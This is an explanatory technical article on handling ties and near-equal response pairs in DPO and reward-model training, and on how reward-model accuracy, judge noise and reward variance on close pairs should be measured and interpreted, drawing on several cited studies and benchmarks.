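All four accuracies are whole multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test had only 240 pairs. The gain at θ = 5 would then be only 17 pairs. If the two models ranked a third of the pairs differently, chance would typically produce a difference of about 9 pairs. With a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, the corrected version won 55.8% of decisive comparisons against ordinary DPO when Llama 3 70B was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2 72B was.

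It's also unclear why the correction helped. The algorithm as written in the paper widens the current gap before putting it into the ordinary loss, so training would settle on an even smaller gap, about 0.8 in the example above instead of 2. Shrinking the gap inside the loss would recover the true value. The experiments may have used that version, since it fits the paper's description of the method as a variant of the margin loss.

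Liu, Ge and Zhu had no human-labeled ties for their last experiment, so they used Llama and Qwen to judge whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama labeled 847 of the more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen labeled 3,553. The researchers then trained Pythia-2.8B on mixtures with different shares of these ties, using either ordinary DPO or a version with the Rao–Kupper loss. The Rao–Kupper version's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties and was clearly above 50% when all the pairs were ties.

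That last result is weaker than it sounds. DPO measures the reward gap between two responses relative to the starting model, so every gap begins at zero, where a tie produces no gradient. A model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss on ties alone should therefore stay unchanged, while ordinary DPO learns from nearly random labels. The comparison suggests that leaving the model unchanged is better than training it on those labels, and a developer could get the same result by dropping the ties.

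### Adding ties to DPO

Chen, Yang and colleagues tested both tie models in DPO and compared them with dropping the ties. Their tasks were Chinese–English and French–English translation and summarizing Reddit posts.

For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two versions with the closest scores formed a tie. For summaries, the researchers first trained a model with ordinary DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest gap for each prompt as a tie. They set both tie models so that equal responses would tie half the time. (They write Davidson's parameter as half of the ν used here, so their value of 1 means ν = 2.)

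Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response as the winner, lowered performance on all three tasks. Adding them with either tie model gave about the same performance as ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone, and the language model moved less from its starting point. Ties reduce this movement because the ideal DPO model leaves the relative probability of two equally good responses unchanged. This could help a developer who wants to limit side effects of training, but the best results were no better than those from dropping the ties.

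The researchers also checked whether the trained models could tell clear pairs from ties, using 3,980 new translation pairs of each kind. The table shows results for the setting where the models did best. The last row uses Davidson's formula to decide what counts as a tie, and the other rows use Rao and Kupper's.

| Training | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
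| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Ordinary DPO, ties added | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |
| Davidson, ties added | 79.6% | 67.9% | 73.8% |

Ordinary DPO on clear pairs made the model overconfident about ties. It gave tied pairs an average reward gap of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 13.2, so for most of them it strongly favored one response, in no consistent direction. The Rao–Kupper version reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. The average gap on clear pairs also fell, from 8.2 to 2.9, and the spread fell in about the same proportion. These figures therefore show that the model recognized ties better, without showing that it ranked clear pairs any more accurately.

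This experiment used BLEURT and a DPO model to decide which pairs were ties, so it had no human ties either. Near-equal metric scores differ from a human tie because two translations can score almost the same even when one contains an error that any reader would notice.

### Poor fits to real ties

Real ties have been harder to model. When Ameli and colleagues fitted the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models to human votes from Chatbot Arena, both had errors of more than 10% on ties. The researchers attributed this to the models' single tie parameter, so they let the parameter vary by pair of chatbots. To limit the number of parameters, they calculated each pair's value by adding a contribution from each chatbot. This reduced the errors on ties about a hundredfold and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

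Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, found that Davidson's model did worse than much simpler ways of handling ties. He compared machine learning algorithms by their accuracy on many data sets and called a tie when the difference was small relative to the noise. In the largest comparison, with 16 algorithms and 132 data sets, 92% of the observed counts fell within the model's 90% intervals when a tie counted as half a win for each algorithm, and 85% did when ties were dropped. Only 38% did with Davidson's model.

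Part of this gap comes from the test, since only Davidson's model also had to predict the ties. Wainer's formula for the chance of winning when there is no tie may also contain an error. It keeps the tie term in the denominator, so the two sides' chances add up to less than 1, instead of exactly 1 as in Davidson's model. If the software used the printed formula, the model would have fitted badly for that reason alone. The single tie parameter may also have failed here as it did on Chatbot Arena, because two similar algorithms will tie more often than two that are equally accurate on average but succeed on different data sets.

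A more recent objection is that an apparent tie may not mean the compared items are nearly equal. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had a language model compare pairs of texts, such as cover letters, and name the features on which they differed. For each feature, the model could favor the first text, favor the second or leave the feature unmentioned. The researchers argue that classical tie models can't be applied unchanged to this third outcome, even though it resembles a tie. Those models were designed for data in which ties are a minority and indicate near-equality. In this study, the third outcome was the most common, and often meant only that the feature didn't stand out.

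The standard way to add position bias to Davidson's model makes ties most likely when the bias exactly cancels a real difference between the two texts, instead of when the texts are equal. Arnaudo and colleagues therefore modeled the judge's decision to mention a feature separately from its choice of winner, and let position affect only the choice.

The argument about silence applies less directly to a human annotator who clicks "tie", because the click is an explicit judgment. The argument still matters when annotators overlook the one important difference between nearly identical responses, because a tie model will then move the scores of unequal responses closer together.

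### Letting the tie parameter vary

These results suggest that a reward model needs more than one tie parameter. Ameli and colleagues could estimate a contribution for each chatbot because the same chatbots appear in thousands of votes. A reward model mostly sees new responses, so it would have to predict the parameter from the text, for example with a second output computed from the prompt. That output could learn that easy, objective questions produce many ties, so a tie on one would count as weaker evidence about the difference in quality between the responses.

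The threshold could also vary by annotator, since some people call ties more readily than others. Suppose one annotator would call ties on half of all pairs of equally good responses and another on a tenth. When the better response's score is ahead by 1, a decisive vote for it pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.52 if the vote is from the first annotator and 0.31 if it is from the second. The first annotator's decisive votes count for more because they name a winner only when the difference seems large.

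Simulated ties can't settle whether training on ties works better than dropping them. A developer with ties from human annotators can test this by training the same reward model on the same votes in three ways: dropping the ties, counting each tie as half a win for each response, or predicting ties as a third outcome. The developer should then compare how the three versions rank the same held-out pairs with decisive votes, because a test that includes ties would favor the version trained to predict them.

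## Measuring reward model accuracy on close pairs

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the model scores the human-chosen response higher. On close pairs, low accuracy can mean that the reward model is poor or that annotators' choices are almost random, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose a randomly chosen annotator prefers response A with probability p. A reward model that scores A higher matches that annotator's label with probability p, and one that scores B higher matches it with probability 1 − p. The best possible result, on average, is the larger of the two. Over a whole test set, this gives

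accuracy ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

When two responses have a gap of 0.2, 55% of annotators choose the better one. A reward model that ranks all such pairs correctly will therefore score about 55% against the annotators' choices. On a test of 1,000 of these pairs, its score would usually fall between 52% and 58% by chance. If half the test pairs have a gap of 0.2 and half a gap of 2, the highest expected score is about 72%.

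Nobody knows p for each pair, but agreement between two independent annotators puts limits on the ceiling. Write μ for the size of the margin, |2p − 1|. The ceiling is (1 + average μ)/2, and agreement is (1 + average μ²)/2. Because μ lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of μ² and at most the square root of that average. So

agreement ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

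If two annotators agree on 60% of forced choices, the highest expected accuracy for a reward model predicting individual choices is between 60% and 72%. It is 72% if the majority is the same size on every pair, and 60% if annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The students who compared stories by GPT-5 and other models agreed 51.9% of the time, so no reward model could be expected to predict more than about 60% of their individual choices.

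The ceiling shows how much a model has improved over guessing relative to the most it could improve. An accuracy of 55% is 5 points above guessing. That is five sixths of the possible gain if the ceiling is 56%, but only a quarter if the ceiling is 70%.

### Llama 2's accuracy by preference strength

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety in 2023. Touvron and colleagues report each final model's accuracy, broken down by the annotator's grade. The table shows each model's results on its own test set.

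| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All test pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The 54.7% accuracy in the helpfulness column could be close to the best possible or far below it. If 55% of annotators would choose the better response in these pairs, the model is almost as accurate as it can be. If 65% would, it has achieved less than a third of the possible gain over guessing. Finding the actual percentage would require more votes on the same pairs.

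A change in the mix of test pairs can move the average even when the reward model stays the same. Suppose 40% of the pairs are "significantly better", 30% "better", 20% "slightly better" and 10% "negligibly better". The helpfulness model's average accuracy is then

0.4 × 80.7 + 0.3 × 67.5 + 0.2 × 60.9 + 0.1 × 54.7 = 70.2%

If the shares are reversed, to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the same model averages 61.7%. A developer who saw only the averages would conclude that the reward model had become 8.5 points worse. Llama 2's labels moved in this direction during training, as "significantly better" became rarer and "negligibly better" became more common.

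Meta's averages show the same effect. The safety model was more accurate at every grade, by almost 14 points on the clearest pairs, yet its overall average was only 1.3 points higher. If the safety test set had contained the same mix of grades as the helpfulness test set, the safety model's lead would have been at least 4.8 points. The safety test set must therefore have contained a larger share of close pairs.

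### Building a more informative test

Reporting accuracy separately for each grade removes most of the effect of a changing mix of grades. Ideally, the grade and the label the model has to predict should come from different annotators. Otherwise, the "significantly better" group contains the votes annotators were surest of, as well as the pairs with the widest gaps in quality.

Reporting by grade can't correct for new responses that are harder to judge within a grade. For that, a developer needs a frozen test set, which never changes, and a fresh one made from the latest chat model's responses. Suppose the developer tests an old and a new reward model on both, with these results:

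| | Frozen test set | Fresh test set |
|---|---|---|
| January's reward model | 68% | 60% |
| June's reward model | 69% | 64% |

June's model is better on both sets, by 1 point on the frozen set and 4 points on the fresh pairs. If the developer had tested each model only on the pairs available at the time, accuracy would have appeared to fall from 68% to 64%, because the fresh pairs are harder. Testing only on the frozen set would have missed the larger gain on the responses that the reward model now has to score.

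Collecting several votes per test pair and using the majority as the label raises the highest accuracy a reward model can be expected to reach. The table shows how often a perfect reward model would match the majority.

| Annotators who prefer the better response | One vote | Five votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99% |

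Five votes help a lot when 70% of annotators prefer the same response, but very little on near-ties. Measuring p for each pair takes even more votes. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating p to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 labels when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required. It is much cheaper to collect a second vote on a large random sample of test pairs and use the agreement rate to set limits on the ceiling.

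A majority label also hides how divided the annotators were. If 60% prefer A, a good reward model should give A about a 60% chance of winning, not 95%. This property is called calibration. A developer can check it by grouping pairs by the model's predicted probability and counting how often annotators chose the favored response in each group. (A reward model trained with margins exaggerates its gaps, so the developer has to rescale its scores first.)

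The ordinary training loss on held-out pairs reflects both accuracy and calibration. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A in every pair. A model that gives A a 60% chance has an average loss of 0.67, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.98. Both models have the same accuracy, but the overconfident one has a higher loss than a model that always predicts 50%, whose loss is 0.69. The "calibrated accuracy" that Lin and colleagues use is instead higher for the overconfident model, at 58%, than for the well-calibrated one, at 52%.

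### Reward models and responses of similar quality

Using responses from different models doesn't guarantee variety in a test set. *Artificial Hivemind* compared 25 language models on 100 open-ended prompts, with 50 responses per model for each prompt. It measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Average similarity between two models' responses to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of responses compared it to a weaver.

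Responses from a single model were even more alike, though similar texts can still differ in quality. For 79% of model-prompt combinations, average similarity was above 0.8. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different prompts, so some of the difference comes from the topic.

The researchers then compared human ratings with scores from six leading reward models, four AI judges and 56 language models. Each language model's score was based on how predictable the response was to that model. Twenty-five people rated each response, so the average rating was a fairly precise measure of opinion. All three kinds of score matched human ratings less well on responses of similar quality and on those that divided annotators.

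*Artificial Hivemind* interprets this drop as a weakness in the models, but some drop would occur even if they judged similar responses as well as any others. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The score's correlation with quality is then 0.71. If the researchers keep only responses of similar quality, and this halves the standard deviation of quality, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the errors are no larger. Some of the high-disagreement groups were also very small. The smallest contained only 15 responses, the most disputed 2% of 750.

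*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI judge against people on a different kind of task, in which AI agents had to rebuild diagrams from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each slide out of 100, while people compared two slides at a time and could call a tie. The table shows how often the judge gave the higher score to the slide a person preferred, leaving out the ties.

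| Gap between the judge's scores | One run of the judge | Average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Overall | 72.4% | 75.1% |

With 306 votes in the lowest group, 46.7% is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The judge's own noise helps explain this. A slide's score typically varied by about 3 points between runs, so the gap between two slides would vary by more than 4. Averaging three runs raised agreement most for gaps under 2 points, but those gaps still predicted human choices little better than chance. (The three-run figures leave out pairs with exactly equal scores, which may account for part of the change.)

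Some disagreements came from different criteria. The judge took off points when a slide was hard to edit, while people seemed to care more about its appearance, although their instructions mentioned both.

Fan and colleagues note that the judge agreed with a person more often (72.4%) than two people agreed with each other (59.1%). A judge can do this without being better than a person. If 70% of people prefer A, a judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time. The comparison may also be uneven, because the judge's figure excludes human ties and the figure for people may include them. When the researchers counted ties as a third answer, the judge agreed with people 51–53% of the time.

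Developers who use an AI judge to label test pairs should run it more than once. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts, then repeated the test with nothing changed. The result changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts, but these changes mostly canceled out, so the models' overall score moved by only about 1 point.

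These changes were concentrated on close pairs. Yorke took the judge's margin of preference from a separate run, so the same random variation couldn't affect both the margin and the count of changes. On prompts where the margin was zero, 43.4% of results changed, compared with about 5% at the two widest margins.

A judge can become more repeatable without becoming more accurate. When Yorke used shorter instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of results changed between runs. But the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, so the judge was more consistent partly because it named fewer winners.

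### RewardBench 2's ties test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the problem of noisy labels by testing mostly on questions with verifiable answers. In five of its six parts, a reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The sixth part, Ties, has 102 questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer. The Ties score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers.

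Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6, and a wrong one 3.0. The correct answers differ by at most 0.4 and score at least 1.6 above the wrong one, so the model passes both checks. If the correct answers scored 5.0, 4.6 and 3.2 instead, the ranking would still be right, but the model would fail the second check. Training on those scores would push a language model towards the highest-scoring color more strongly than away from some wrong answers.

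Of the reward models in the 2025 paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score, an average of 84.1 across the six parts, and it scored 81.2 on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b had the best Ties score, 90.6, and averaged 80.5 overall. Training data made a large difference. A reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on Ties with one data set, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both combined. For each of these three scores, Malik and colleagues report the best result from several training settings, which inflates them.

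Newer Ties scores are hard to compare with these. *VERA* (2026) has its judges select answers without scoring margins, and states that its Ties results aren't comparable with the published ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the Ties questions because they don't fit its test format. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists 188 test subjects and marks the overall benchmark as not saturated.

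Responses to a benchmark question can be tied in quality even when only one is labeled correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged a question asking for a copy of McDonald's Big Mac sauce. The two responses it examined both gave a reasonable recipe, one detailed and one concise, but the benchmark counts only one as correct. In another case, the response labeled correct refused to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds, while a rejected response wrote a harmless outline.

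Some test sets remove most near-ties on purpose. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers text and images, keeps only pairs on which human experts strongly agreed. People score over 90% on it, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 66–75%. A score of 75% therefore leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas on a test made up mostly of close pairs it could be the best achievable score. But a test without near-ties can't measure how well a judge handles them.

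The Ties questions only partly fill that gap. They test whether a reward model favors one equally correct answer over another, but not whether it can compare two long responses with different merits.

### Effects on the trained model

Touvron and colleagues judged that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. They did not run an experiment comparing reward models that differed only in accuracy on close pairs.

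Overall accuracy is useful for some purposes, such as predicting how well a reward model will pick the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model, and overall RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. Ties scores were less closely related to that quality, but most of the tasks had verifiable answers, so the results would barely reflect a model's ability to choose between two good essays.

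The link between RewardBench 2 scores and language model performance was much weaker when the researchers trained language models with reinforcement learning. They used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, which averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced language models with similar averages, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved. Some high-scoring reward models produced much worse language models because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. A developer should therefore test a reward model on responses from the language model it will train.

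In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model most needs to rank the best responses correctly. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common and low-scoring ones rarer. In their mathematical model, training multiplies the probability of a response by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and a smaller β means stronger training.

Suppose r is a response's rank from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and β is 0.1. With a perfect reward model, the trained model beats the starting model 90% of the time. If the reward model instead reverses the order of responses within one half of the range but orders all other pairs correctly, it is right on 75% of random pairs, whichever half it reverses.

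| Reward model's error | Accuracy on random pairs | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Reverses the worse half | 75% | 90% |
| Reverses the better half | 75% | 60% |

Mistakes about poor responses barely matter because the trained model seldom writes such responses. This doesn't contradict Touvron and colleagues, since two good responses can still differ clearly. If the reward model reverses the ranking of only the best tenth of responses, which are closer in quality, the win rate falls by 1 point. With stronger training, at β = 0.01, the same error lowers the win rate from 99% to 91%. Close pairs of good responses therefore matter more when developers train harder against the reward model.

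Zhang and colleagues tested this with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that an AI model uses to score responses. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by comparing responses from either a "good" model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or a "great" one (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting scores, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's answers against those of Qwen3-8B.

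| Rubric used for training | General prompts | LMArena prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not refined | 31.3% | 29.7% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one good pair | 33.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one great pair | 36.8% | 33.1% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four great pairs | 38.7% | 34.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined on four great pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

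Great pairs led to higher win rates than good ones in all four columns, though by only 0.3 points on LMArena prompts. This supports the idea that distinctions between strong responses can help. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the trained models. A reward model trained on human votes could also behave differently, because the votes on such pairs might be mostly noise.

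Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model very slowly if it gives the model's likely responses almost equal scores. They measure the spread as

reward variance = ½ × average of (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two random responses to the same prompt. The minimum training time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance raised to the power −1/3. If all the gaps shrink to a tenth of their size, the variance falls a hundredfold and the minimum time becomes about 4.6 times as long.

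In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward model whose scores varied more could work better than the true reward. They first put the reward models' scores on a common scale, since multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without adding information. The variance also depends on the language model, so one reward model can separate an early model's responses well but give a later model's responses nearly equal scores.

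Higher reward variance is useful only if it reflects real differences in quality. On the rainbow question, a reward model that scores "red" far above "green" has higher variance, but it teaches the language model an arbitrary preference. If all the responses the language model is likely to write are equally good, the correct reward variance is zero, and the language model has nothing left to learn from that prompt.
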